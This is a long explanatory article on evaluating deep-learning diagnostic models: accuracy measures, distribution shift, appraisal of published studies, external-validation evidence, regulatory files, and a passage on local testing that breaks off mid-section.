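# Deep-learning diagnosis on new patients: testing whether it works and auditing the rule it has learned

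## What a diagnostic model learns and how its accuracy is measured

A diagnostic model is a computer program that takes patient data, such as a chest X-ray or laboratory results, and returns a score for the presence of a disease. Many are now built with deep learning, in which a program made of many layers of simple arithmetic is adjusted to fit cases that have already been diagnosed. Radiology is the main field of use. By June 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised 950 devices that use AI or machine learning, 723 of them in radiology, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (2026), a review that has not yet been peer-reviewed.

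A hospital considering a diagnostic model needs to know whether the model will diagnose the hospital's own patients correctly often enough. It may also want to know what the model bases its diagnoses on. Both the accuracy of the diagnoses and the basis for them depend on how training works.

### How training produces a rule

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from large American hospital systems, and their procedure is typical enough to follow step by step. The input was an image shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. Each image came with a label, pneumonia or no pneumonia. The network, a standard design with 121 layers, combined the pixel values using several million adjustable numbers, the weights, and produced a probability between 0 and 1. A formula known as the loss then measured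 how far this probability lay from the label. Zech and colleagues used cross-entropy, which for an image with label y (1 or 0) and predicted probability p is

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

For a patient with pneumonia, a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a prediction of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, so confident mistakes add most to the loss. After each small batch of images, the training program calculates how to change each weight to lower the loss, and adjusts it slightly in that direction. Over tens of thousands of images, these adjustments produce the learned rule, which is the mapping from image to diagnosis that the final weights contain, without anyone writing any part of it.

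The loss compares the network's prediction with the label, not with whether the patient has pneumonia. The labels came from radiologists' written reports, but the method of extracting them differed between hospitals. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), software with handcrafted language rules searched the reports for positive findings. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the researchers labelled 405 reports by hand and fitted a program to label the rest. At Indiana University, curators read the reports themselves. A network that matched every Mount Sinai label would therefore match what a program extracted from radiologists' reports. Testing has the same weakness, because a model is scored against a reference standard, the test or expert judgement that counts as the true diagnosis, and errors in that standard affect the score.

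Zech and colleagues divided the NIH and Mount Sinai patients into three groups. The training set, 70% of patients, determined the model's weights. The tuning set, 10%, determined when to adjust and end training. When the loss on this set stopped falling, the program cut the size of its weight adjustments tenfold, and after three passes without improvement it stopped. The test set, the remaining 20%, was used only to measure accuracy. Many papers call the tuning set the "validation set", although it does not validate the model in the clinical sense. All images from a given patient have to be in the same set. *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* describes work on MRI scans in which slices from the same patient were placed in different sets, and the reported accuracy was far too high.

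### Rules that clinicians wrote down

Earlier diagnostic programs got their rules from people. The best-known of these expert systems is MYCIN, which a Stanford group built in the 1970s to advise on severe infections. According to van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, it eventually had about 500 rules, each meant to be a self-contained piece of medical knowledge. Rule 36 is typical: if the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic, there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, which measures strength of belief from −1 to 1. The conclusion is weaker if any of the three conditions is uncertain.

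A physician could read these rules while using the program. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN prompts the user to enter whether a patient caught the infection in hospital. The user types WHY, and MYCIN prints the rule it is applying, with the three conditions already established and the one still open. Typing HOW displays the rules behind an earlier conclusion. A specialist who disagreed could point to the rule they thought was wrong, and a programmer could change it without rebuilding the rest.

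A reader can understand a rule without knowing why it is right. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls being puzzled in 1975 by a MYCIN rule against giving tetracycline to children under seven. He knew every word in it but could not see why it was correct. The rule omits the reason, which is that the drug stains growing teeth. His original analysis, *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, traced the difficulty to models of disease that underlie the rules but are not stated in them.

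MYCIN's rules were readable, but finding out whether its advice was good required a test. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, reports one in which eight outside specialists rated prescriptions for ten meningitis patients without knowing that one of the prescribers was a computer. They found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty. The sample was small and favoured difficult cases. Even the best-rated faculty member reached only 62.5%, which shows how uncertain a reference standard can be.

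Anyone who has a trained network's file can print every weight and recompute any prediction. But no single weight stands for a finding such as fluid at the base of the lung, and the file doesn't list the conditions that make up the network's rule. A reader can learn what went in, which labels the training used, how the layers connect and what score came out, but can't read the rule that connects the image to the score. Other kinds of model fitted to data, such as points scores, are short enough to read in full.

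### The measures, from one table

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 340 have pneumonia, and a model correctly classifies 90% of those with pneumonia and 90% of those without it.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 306 | 66 | 372 |
| Not flagged | 34 | 594 | 628 |
| Total | 340 | 660 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags (306 of 340, or 90%). Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag (594 of 660, also 90%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease (306 of 372, or 82%). A clinician looking at a flagged patient needs the positive predictive value, because nobody yet knows whether the patient has the disease.

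The 34% prevalence in this table is roughly that of the Mount Sinai images in the study by Zech and colleagues. Among their Indiana images it was 1.0%. Move the same model, with the same sensitivity and specificity, to 1,000 patients of whom 10 have pneumonia. It flags 9 of the 10, and it also flags 99 of the 990 who are well. Positive predictive value is now 9 out of 108, about 8%, and eleven flags in every twelve are false alarms. In general, with prevalence π,

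PPV = (sensitivity × π) / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

A positive predictive value measured on a ward where many patients have the disease can't be used to predict the value in a screening clinic, where few do. Accuracy, the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, is even more misleading when the disease is rare. If 1% of patients have it, a program that never flags anyone is 99% accurate.

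The table depends on the chosen threshold, the score above which the model calls a case positive. Lowering the threshold flags more people with the disease but also more people without it, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. To imitate a screening programme, Zech and colleagues set the threshold separately on each test set to give 95% sensitivity. This requires labelled cases from the site where the model is used. A hospital that uses a threshold set elsewhere cannot assume it will get the same sensitivity.

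AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that the model scores a random diseased patient above a random disease-free one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 340 sick and 660 well patients in the table form 224,400 pairs of one sick and one well patient. In 81% of these pairs the model flags only the sick patient, so the order is right, and in 1% it flags only the well patient, so the order is wrong. In the remaining 18% both patients fall on the same side of the threshold, and the table does not show which one scored higher. The table is therefore consistent with any AUC from 0.81 to 0.99. A clinic also cannot tell from a published AUC alone how many false alarms it will get at the threshold it uses.

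A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the patients given a probability of 0.8 should have the disease. Calibration is independent of how well the model ranks patients. Halving every probability from a well-calibrated model leaves the order of patients, and hence the AUC, unchanged, but every stated risk is then half the true one. Calibration matters most when clinicians act on the probability itself, for instance by ordering a scan whenever the risk exceeds 10%.

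### What changes between one group of patients and another

Each of these measures describes a model's performance on a particular group of patients. Internal validation tests the model on held-out patients from the same source as the training data. External validation uses patients from a source that contributed nothing to training, and local validation is external validation on patients of the hospital that intends to use the model. An internal test set usually shares its scanners, reporting habits and selection of patients with the training set, so it can overstate how well the model will do elsewhere, as *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* points out. Performance can also vary within one institution. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports a COVID-19 model whose AUC was 0.76 on one dataset and 0.67 on another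 from almost a year later.

Differences between training and deployment data are called distribution shift. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) divides it into three kinds, where X is the patient data and Y is the diagnosis: changes in P(X), the distribution of inputs; in P(Y), the frequency of the disease; and in P(Y|X), the probability of the diagnosis given the findings. Each kind affects different measures of accuracy.

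| What changes | Sensitivity, specificity and AUC | Positive predictive value | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs | Can move | Can move | Holds only if the model is also right about the new inputs |
| The disease frequency | Hold | Moves | Fails |
| The relation of findings to label | Can move | Can move | Fails |

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model trained on elderly patients and used on younger ones, where the same diagnostic logic applies to both groups. A model that had learned P(Y|X) exactly would remain calibrated, but its sensitivity and AUC could still fall if the younger group had more borderline cases. Real networks approximate P(Y|X) only where they had training data, so their calibration may also worsen on unfamiliar inputs. A new scanner is a harder case because it produces a different image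 of the same disease. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) treats this separately as conditional shift, a change in P(X|Y), the way a disease appears. Under conditional shift, there is no reason to expect any of these measures to hold.

Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same, as when an outbreak makes a disease more common without altering how it looks. Sensitivity and specificity stay the same because each is calculated within one column of the table, and only the sizes of the columns have changed. AUC stays the same for the same reason. Positive predictive value changes, as the arithmetic above showed, and so does calibration. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a sepsis model underestimates risk when it is moved from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis to one where 20% do. Under pure label shift, Bayes' rule shows that the odds should be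 2.25 times as high, so a patient to whom the model gives a 30% risk has a true risk of about 49%. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on computer-aided detection of early cancer in the oesophagus, identifies recalibration, the choice of decision threshold and performance assessment as the stages where a change of prevalence needs most care. In practice, an outbreak may also bring in milder cases, and then sensitivity changes too.

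Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), meaning that the same findings now go with a different label. New guidelines or a new definition of the outcome can cause it, and *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* ranks it as the most severe form of shift. Suppose revised criteria count 60 of the unflagged, disease-free patients in the table as diseased. The patients and their scores are the same, but sensitivity drops from 90% to about 77% (306 out of 400). Monitoring the inputs would not reveal this because they have not changed, so someone has to check new labels. The cause can also be something absent from the data. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026), on cancer recurrence, mentions differing standards of care and unrecorded genetic alterations.

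Hospitals usually differ in more than one of these ways. In the data of Zech and colleagues, patients averaged 63 years old at Mount Sinai and 47 at the NIH, pneumonia was almost thirty times as frequent at Mount Sinai, and the two hospitals' labels came from different software. Calibration was very poor when a network trained at one hospital made predictions for the other's patients. The slope of observed against predicted frequency, which should be 1, was 0.047 for the network trained at Mount Sinai and 10.4 for the one trained at the NIH.

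### Whether the rule works, and whether anyone can tell what it is

In the same study, after outside reviewers had commented on the analysis, Zech and colleagues tested a trivial model whose rule anyone can understand. It ignored the X-ray and gave each patient the average pneumonia rate of the hospital system the image came from. The model reached an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH test patients, but it is useless to a doctor at Mount Sinai, where every patient gets the same score and the AUC is 0.5.

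The network trained on both hospital systems is the reverse case. Nobody could write down its rule, but on the Mount Sinai test patients alone it had an AUC of 0.805, so it did separate the sick from the well there. (Whether 0.805 is good enough for clinical use is a further judgement, which depends on the threshold and on what a missed case costs.)

Even if the network works, it still matters what rule it has learned. Its AUC was 0.931 on the pooled patients, compared with 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Most pairs of a sick and a well patient in the pooled set come from different hospital systems, and a network can rank many of those pairs correctly by telling the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues found that networks could identify the hospital system from the image for more than 99.9% of X-rays from either place. The pooled AUC therefore doesn't show how much of the network's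 performance came from signs of pneumonia and how much came from signs of the hospital.

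## Judging the published evidence before any local test

Zech and colleagues calculated their pooled AUC correctly, but it would still mislead a hospital that used it to predict the model's performance on its own patients. Other published figures are misleading for other reasons. A hospital can find many of these problems without testing anything, by reading the developer's paper closely, looking up how similar models performed at new sites and checking what the regulator has published.

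### Reading the developer's study

The first thing to check is how the developers divided their data, because a mistake there affects every figure in the paper. If images of one patient are in both the training set and the test set, this is a form of data leakage, in which training draws on information about the test cases. The mistake is easy to make with HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 magnified photographs of skin lesions, because it contains several photographs of the same lesion. A random split by image can put one photograph of a mole in the training set and another in the test set, and the network may then classify the second correctly by recognising the mole.

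Vaussenat, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroPlast*, measured how much difference this makes. They divided HAM10000 into five parts and tested EfficientNet-B0, a widely used image network, on each part after training it on the other four. Accuracy was 89.9% when they divided the collection by image and 85.0% when they kept all photographs of a lesion in the same part. The error rate therefore rose by about half, from about 10% to 15%. Accuracy fell by 4.4 and 2.2 percentage points for two other networks. Even a split by lesion is lenient, since one patient may have several lesions, and these can end up in both the training and test data.

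Often a reader can't tell which kind of split the developers used. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* (Bravo-Gonzalez, Dominguez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 diagnostic studies of a cancer inside the eye, only five of which explicitly split the data by patient. One of the other eight used images from 183 people, which the developers expanded to 2,048 images by adding altered copies of each. It reported 99% accuracy but gave no details of the split. If the developers made the copies before dividing the data, near-duplicates were in both the training and test sets.

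Leakage doesn't always raise the score. In their first version, Vaussenat and colleagues balanced the numbers of sick and healthy patients in a COVID-19 X-ray collection before splitting it into training and test sets, so the test cases influenced how they prepared the training data. When they corrected this and ran the experiment again, accuracy rose from 99.46% to 99.54%. Without the second run, they wouldn't have known that the error was harmless.

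The next question is who made the labels. *Radiology artificial intelligence* (RAISE), a 2022 review by Kelly, Judge and colleagues, examined 535 deep-learning papers from 2015 to 2019. The reference standard was the radiology report in 66% of them, an expert panel or another specialty's report in 19%, and pathology in 9%. One of the uveal melanoma studies used stricter criteria, counting a lesion as benign only after at least 24 months without growth, and as melanoma only with documented growth or a pathology result. Biopsy is stronger evidence than opinion, but clinicians order biopsies only for patients they suspect of having the disease, so a study limited to biopsied patients leaves out everyone who looked well.

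The next check is how the study selected its patients. Ideally, the developers included every eligible patient in order of arrival. If they picked clear cases of the disease and clearly healthy controls, they left out the borderline patients on whom a model is most likely to fail. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) describes a program for finding neck fractures on CT that was tested on 50 cases with a fracture and 50 without. Sensitivity was 86% and specificity 70%. Because half the patients had a fracture, positive predictive value works out at 74%. In an emergency department where 2% of scanned patients have a fracture, it would be about 6%, even if sensitivity and specificity held.

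Papers are often vague about how patients and images were selected. *Machine Learning for diagnosis of malignant thyroid nodules based on thyroid ultrasound*, a 2025 review, found that several studies did not make clear whether patients were consecutive, and that exclusion criteria were often poorly described. Of the 35 studies in *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection* (2022), eight excluded poor images and the other 27 did not mention image quality. A clinic that produces some blurred images needs to know whether a study excluded such images or did not report on image quality.

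The threshold should come from data other than the test set. A developer who looks at the test results and then picks the threshold with the best balance of sensitivity and specificity has tuned the model on the test, and the results will overstate how well it performs. In *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) set each threshold at the Korean hospital where they developed their models and kept it unchanged at two other sites. One network had a sensitivity of 86.9% and a specificity of 92.8% at the first hospital. At a second Korean hospital the figures were 72.8% and 72.5%, which is the performance that hospital would have got if it had started using the model with the threshold as supplied.

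Researchers also have to settle the training method in advance. On a set of pneumonia X-rays, the standard procedure of Vaussenat and colleagues failed in three of five rounds because the network called every image pneumonia. They then designed a special training schedule, which reached 97.9% accuracy. A general rule that they applied in the same way to all their datasets reached 92.5%. They reported both figures and treated the higher one as exploratory, but many researchers would have published only the higher one.

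The final check is whether any test site was independent of the training data. The word "validation" in an abstract does not show that one was, as Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation"*. In *The Impact of Lesion Focus on the Performance of AI-Based Melanoma Classification* (2026), for instance, the "validation" images are a random quarter of ISIC 2019, the public skin-lesion collection that also supplied the training images.

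That paper also mentions that HAM10000 contributes images to ISIC 2019. This overlap casts doubt on a result in *Integrating features of radiomics and CNN models for early skin cancer detection* (2026), where a model trained on ISIC 2019 reached 96.3% accuracy, with 90.8% sensitivity for melanoma, on HAM10000. Its developers call HAM10000 external and take the result as confirmation that the model did not memorise peculiarities of ISIC 2019. Unless they first removed the shared images, the model had trained on many of its test cases. A reader can spot this in a few minutes by looking up where each dataset came from.

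Many papers report no test on an external dataset. The thyroid reviewers read 211 papers in full and excluded 184, most of them for lacking an external dataset. In the breast and cervical cancer review, 11 of 35 studies had one.

### Reporting guidelines and bias tools

Three documents cover these checks more formally. Two are reporting guidelines, which list what authors should disclose. TRIPOD+AI (2024) has 27 items and applies to prediction models of any kind, from regression to deep learning. Authors following it describe where the data came from, who was eligible, how they defined the outcome, why the sample was large enough and how they handled missing values. They also report calibration and discrimination (how well the model ranks patients), describe any steps they took to address fairness, and state whether others can get the data and code.

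STARD-AI (2025) is a 40-item reporting checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy. Authors who follow it state whether patients were consecutive, whether the threshold was fixed beforehand, and whether the people who established the true diagnosis knew the model's output. The items added for AI include reporting how the developers assembled, labelled and divided the data.

PROBAST+AI (2025) is a tool for judging a study. It has 16 questions on how the developers built the model and 18 on how they evaluated it, grouped under participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. A reviewer uses the answers to rate the risk of bias, and also rates applicability, which is how closely the study's patients, inputs and outcome match the reader's own. Applicability is especially important to a hospital, because even a well-conducted study is little help if its patients differ too much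 from the hospital's.

A paper can satisfy a reporting guideline and still be badly biased, provided it discloses the bias. Ratings of bias also depend on the tool used. Suleman and colleagues rated five of the six studies they reviewed as low risk using QUADAS-2, an older instrument for diagnostic tests in general, which has no question on overlap between training and test data. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning* (2026), a review of detecting macular degeneration from retinal photographs, rated only two of 14 studies as low risk, six as high risk and six as unclear.

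### How often accuracy falls at a new site

Suppose the developer's study passes every check but did not include the hospital's own patients. The best guide to what will happen there is what has happened to similar models. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, compared internal and external AUC for 86 algorithms from 83 studies. Of these, 70 (81%) did worse on outside data. Ridley, in *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, gives the distribution:

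| Change in AUC on external data | Share of 86 algorithms |
|---|---|
| Fell by 0.10 or more | 24.4% |
| Fell by 0.05 to 0.10 | 24.4% |
| Changed by less than 0.05 | 46.5% |
| Rose by 0.05 to 0.10 | 3.5% |
| Rose by 0.10 or more | 1.1% |

The often-quoted 81% counts every model whose score fell, however slightly. Even if every model transferred perfectly, chance would make about half of them score lower on a second test. The 24% that lost at least 0.10 is a more useful figure for someone deciding whether to buy. Only three of the studies collected any data prospectively, the external datasets were generally smaller than the development sets, and the studies differed too much to pool. Publication bias is also possible, since a developer whose model failed elsewhere has little reason to publish the result.

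RAISE looks milder at first sight. Among the 77 studies that allowed a direct comparison, performance fell by 6% on average, with a range from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. However, this average mixes different measures. The most common task in RAISE was outlining structures in an image, usually scored by the overlap between the model's outline and an expert's, and a fall in overlap is not the same as a fall in AUC. Kelly and colleagues also suspect publication bias, because so many of the published scores were high. The two reviews may in fact agree fairly well. In RAISE, 17 of the 77 studies (22%) did not stay within a 10% drop, which is close to the 24% of algorithms that lost 0.10 or more of AUC. (They cover some of the same years, so this is not fully independent confirmation.)

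Suleman and colleagues reviewed newer work from 2022 to 2025 and reported a median fall in AUC of about 0.03 and specificity losses of up to 24 percentage points. I would put much less weight on this review because it found only six eligible studies.

Only four of the six studies gave an AUC for both internal and external data, so the median is based on four numbers. The 24-point loss comes from the neck-fracture study alone, where specificity fell from 94% to 70% in an older group of trauma patients. That 70% was measured on 50 fracture-free cases, so its margin of error is about 13 points either way. Specificity rose in two of the four studies that gave it for both settings. "Up to 24 points" is therefore a warning that a large loss can happen, but it doesn't indicate how often. The review's main table also lists a study of the nasopharynx as one of prostate cancer detection.

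The macular degeneration review cannot show how a model's performance changes between internal and external testing. Pooled sensitivity was 0.91 in studies with external validation and 0.90 in those without, but these were different models tested on different patients. Measuring the change requires internal and external results for the same model, and only one of the 13 studies in *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (2026), on three-dimensional mammography, had both.

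Wide use of a model is not evidence that it is accurate. The best-known failure at a new site involved the Epic Sepsis Model, a regression model, which is simpler than a deep-learning model. It was built into a widely used American records system and was already running in hundreds of hospitals when Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the threshold in use, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis. These results apply to the version tested; Epic later revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own data.

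### What a fall looks like for one disease

A hospital that wants to detect melanoma needs to know how a network's sensitivity for melanoma changes on new patients, and the average change in AUC is a poor guide to that. Vaussenat and colleagues took a network trained on HAM10000, which they describe as a Vienna collection, and applied it unchanged to BCN20000, from Barcelona. Overall accuracy fell from 81.7% to 65.2%, and sensitivity for melanoma fell from 45.2% to 18.6%, so the network missed more than four in five melanomas in the Barcelona data.

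The network already did badly on the Vienna images, where it missed more than half the melanomas. Its overall accuracy there was still high because about 67% of the images show ordinary moles, and it recognised 95.6% of those. It was also a fairly weak network, trained from scratch, and Vaussenat and colleagues call their models benchmark artifacts rather than tools for use. The size of the drop therefore doesn't predict how much worse a commercial product would do.

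Other melanoma models have also performed worse on outside data. *MEL-IA* (2026) describes a system for hospital use whose sensitivity for melanoma fell from 88% in cross-validation to 60% on HAM10000, while specificity rose from 95% to 98%. Its developers consider this reasonably robust, though the system missed 40% of the melanomas in HAM10000. In *Evaluating deep learning-based melanoma classification using immunohistochemistry and routine histology* (2024), a classifier for stained tissue had an AUC of 0.96 internally, but 0.75 and 0.81 at two outside centres.

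AUC can also stay high while the model's decisions get much worse. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage* (2026) reports a classifier whose AUC fell only from 0.926 to 0.880 on smartphone photographs, while its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, fell from 74.3% to 54.9%. The mix of diagnoses also changed, so the smartphone cameras may not be the cause. Vaussenat and colleagues found a similar pattern when they took a pneumonia model trained on children's X-rays from Guangzhou and tested it on X-rays from Qatar and Bangladesh. AUC was still 0.949 and sensitivity 99.4%, but specificity was 59.4%, so the model flagged about four in ten normal X-rays as pneumonia.

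### When results hold or improve

Some models do as well or better elsewhere. Lee and colleagues' network, whose AUC fell from 0.961 to 0.818 at the second Korean hospital, reached 0.963 on MIMIC-IV, a collection of American intensive-care records. Part of the reason may be how they chose the patients. They required at least 72 hours of earlier data for patients who developed kidney injury, but only 12 for everyone else. The median stay in the American group was 1.6 days, so three days of records was unusual, and a model might use the length of the record as a sign of kidney injury.

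The good result was also for the easiest version of the task, recognising kidney injury at its onset. When the same type of network predicted injury 72 hours ahead, AUC was 0.944 at the home hospital and 0.648 in the American data. Even at onset, where AUC was unchanged, positive predictive value fell from 61.0% to 32.9% in the American data, largely because kidney injury was less than half as common there.

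Bravo-Gonzalez and colleagues describe a model for predicting which moles in the eye will become melanoma. Its AUC was 0.864 at the hospital that supplied the training data and 0.931 at the Mayo Clinic. The area under its precision–recall curve more than doubled at Mayo, and this measure tends to rise with the proportion of patients who have the disease. The Mayo patients may therefore have included more melanomas, or more obvious ones. Yu, Mohajer and Eng advise caution when a model scores higher on external data, because leakage or an unrepresentative dataset can cause this.

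A small external test can also make a model's performance look stable. Another eye model in the same review had an AUC of 0.88 both internally and externally, but the external test had 53 images, and sensitivity fell from 100% to 80%. A model for classifying bone lesions on CT, included by Suleman and colleagues, is more encouraging. It used data from five hospitals, and its accuracy fell only from 92.3% internally to 91.1% externally. Training on data from several hospitals probably helps, although six studies are too few to show how much.

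### What regulators' files contain

FDA authorisation does not replace reading the evidence, because some devices are authorised without a clinical performance study. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, reviewed the public files on all 903 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had listed by the end of August 2024. The files reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (55.9%), stated that there had been none for 218 (24.1%), and did not specify for the other 180.

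The reported studies are often hard to assess. Of the 505 studies, 193 were retrospective, 41 were prospective without randomisation and 12 were randomised. The files gave no design for the other 259. Sensitivity was available for 183 devices and AUC for 82, often without a clear description of the patients. Most files had no results by age or sex.

American law explains much of this. About 97% of the devices came through the 510(k) pathway, in which a manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market and may not have to run a clinical test. Windecker and colleagues also found that 43 devices had been recalled, and that only 30% of these had a reported clinical study, compared with 57% of the rest. But two-thirds of the recalled devices included hardware, compared with a quarter of the others, so these figures don't establish that the missing studies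 led to the recalls.

Japanese files are more specific in places. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues, 2026) covers the package inserts of 20 approved radiology products. None gave the age, sex and nationality or ethnicity of the test patients, and 16 gave only the number of cases. Five products look for signs of COVID-19 pneumonia on CT. Four of these had specificities between 37% and 47% at the main threshold reported, so they flagged more than half of the patients without the disease. A breast ultrasound product had 100% sensitivity per case and 2.2% specificity, so it flagged almost everybody.

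Other inserts show how little test evidence a hospital may have. One lung-nodule product was tested on 232 American cases, and another on 36 cases. For an X-ray product that detects signs of pneumonia, the insert reports results at two thresholds on the same 297 images. The lower threshold gives a sensitivity of 98.1% and a specificity of 36.6%, and the higher one gives a sensitivity of 53.8% and a specificity of 91.6%. A buyer therefore can't tell how the product will perform without knowing which threshold the hospital will use.

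Kikuchi and colleagues looked only at package inserts, and Windecker and colleagues only at what the FDA makes public. A manufacturer may have better evidence in a journal article or its own files, so a hospital should ask for it. If the manufacturer can't supply results from a test on patients like the hospital's own, authorisation is not a substitute for such a test.

### Whether larger, more general models transfer better

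The models discussed so far learned one task from one or a few collections. Developers first train a medical foundation model on a very large and varied set of images, usually without diagnoses attached, then adapt it to particular tasks with a smaller number of labelled cases. There is a reasonable argument that it should transfer better, because it has been trained on images from more kinds of camera and patient before it learns the task.

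Evidence that it does so on patients from other centres, whose data played no part in development, is weaker than the argument suggests. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025) follows good practice by using versions of HAM10000 and BCN20000 cleaned to prevent leakage for most of its experiments. But it divides each collection into 60% for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing, so a model tested on BCN20000 images from Barcelona has already trained on others from the same collection, which makes the test internal validation. In the uveal melanoma review, a model based on RETFound, a foundation model for retinal images, reached an AUC of 0.90 on patients drawn at random from the same collection as its training patients. Bravo-Gonzalez and colleagues say such models could improve results across centres, but this is a hope for future work.

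Vaussenat and colleagues found that networks pretrained on 1.2 million everyday photographs did better on HAM10000 than their own network trained from scratch, by 5.5 points for EfficientNet-B0. They tested only the from-scratch network on the Barcelona data, so the study doesn't show whether the pretrained networks would have kept their advantage there. A convincing test would train a foundation model and a conventional one on the same labelled cases, then evaluate both, unchanged, on the same patients from another hospital.

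General-purpose language models work from text and need no training on a hospital's cases, so there is no home hospital whose results can be compared with those from a new one. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in April 2026) tested a preview version of o1, an OpenAI model that works through a problem at length before answering. The study used published case reports, written vignettes and the records of 76 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. At triage, when least was known about these emergency patients, the model gave the right diagnosis or one very close to it in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for two experienced physicians.

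This is better evidence than a set of exam questions, because the records were as untidy as usual. But with 76 patients, a score of 67% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* points out that the model also had only text, whereas a doctor sees and hears the patient. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey noted that the task was to offer a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time or manage patients.

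In October 2026 *Science* published a study of Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which directs language models through a diagnosis step by step, asking questions and ordering tests. It correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for doctors. On 325 emergency cases the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%. The 2025 preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, had claimed four times the accuracy of experienced physicians. In the published study, the system was 2.3 times as accurate as doctors on the case reports and 1.7 times as accurate on the emergency cases. Such a ratio depends as much on how well the doctors did, and under what conditions, as on the system.

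Journals choose case reports because they are difficult and have a definite answer. Every patient in them has something wrong, so they can't show how often a system would find a disease in someone who is well. A language model may also have been trained on the published cases, which would be leakage of the kind described earlier. The emergency records avoid some of these problems but have others. A second AI program supplied MAI-DxO with details from the existing record. Such a record contains the answers to questions a clinician thought to ask and the results of tests a clinician ordered, so a system that works from it benefits from those decisions. Neither study changed any patient's care, so neither can show whether using the system would have left patients better off.

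Published studies have hardly tested whether accuracy carries over from one hospital to another. The real-patient results for MAI-DxO and o1 both come from one emergency department, at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. MAI-DxO's emergency cases came from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of visits to that department, and the o1 study used 76 of its patients. A hospital whose notes are shorter or in another language has no accuracy measurement to start from.

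## Testing the model on local patients

A hospital can measure the model's accuracy on its own patients by running it, usually for some months, while clinicians work as usual without seeing the output. The computing is often easy, and problems tend to arise in choosing which patients to include, establishing the true diagnosis and handling cases the model can't process. The hospital should write down its decisions on all three before any results come in.

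### The use, and the harm of each error

According to the review *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, deployment begins with defining who will receive the model, when it will run, what information will be available by then, what action will follow and how staff will manage errors. The action matters most to the test. If a flag only moves an X-ray up the radiologist's queue, a false alarm wastes a few minutes. If the hospital uses the same model to remove unflagged X-rays from the queue, a missed cancer may go unseen for months.

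Clinicians must then decide how many false alarms they would accept to find one more patient with the disease. Suppose a flag leads to a CT scan, and they would accept nine unnecessary scans for each one that finds disease. They would then scan anyone whose risk is at least 10%, which is their decision threshold. This threshold reflects a judgement about harm, whereas the model's own threshold is a cut-off on its score. Clinicians who choose the decision threshold after seeing the results can make a poor model look useful by deciding that false alarms do little harm. A dated protocol shows whether they chose the threshold before seeing the results.

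The hospital should also fix the model's own threshold beforehand. If it doesn't want to use the supplier's setting, it should choose a threshold using one group of patients and test that threshold on a later group.

### Which patients, and how many

The test should include every eligible patient in order of arrival. If staff enrol patients only when they have time, the sample will have too few patients from nights and weekends, and perhaps too few of the sickest, who have their X-rays at the bedside. Two signs of this are that far fewer patients were enrolled than the department examined, and that the disease is much more or less common among enrolled patients than usual.

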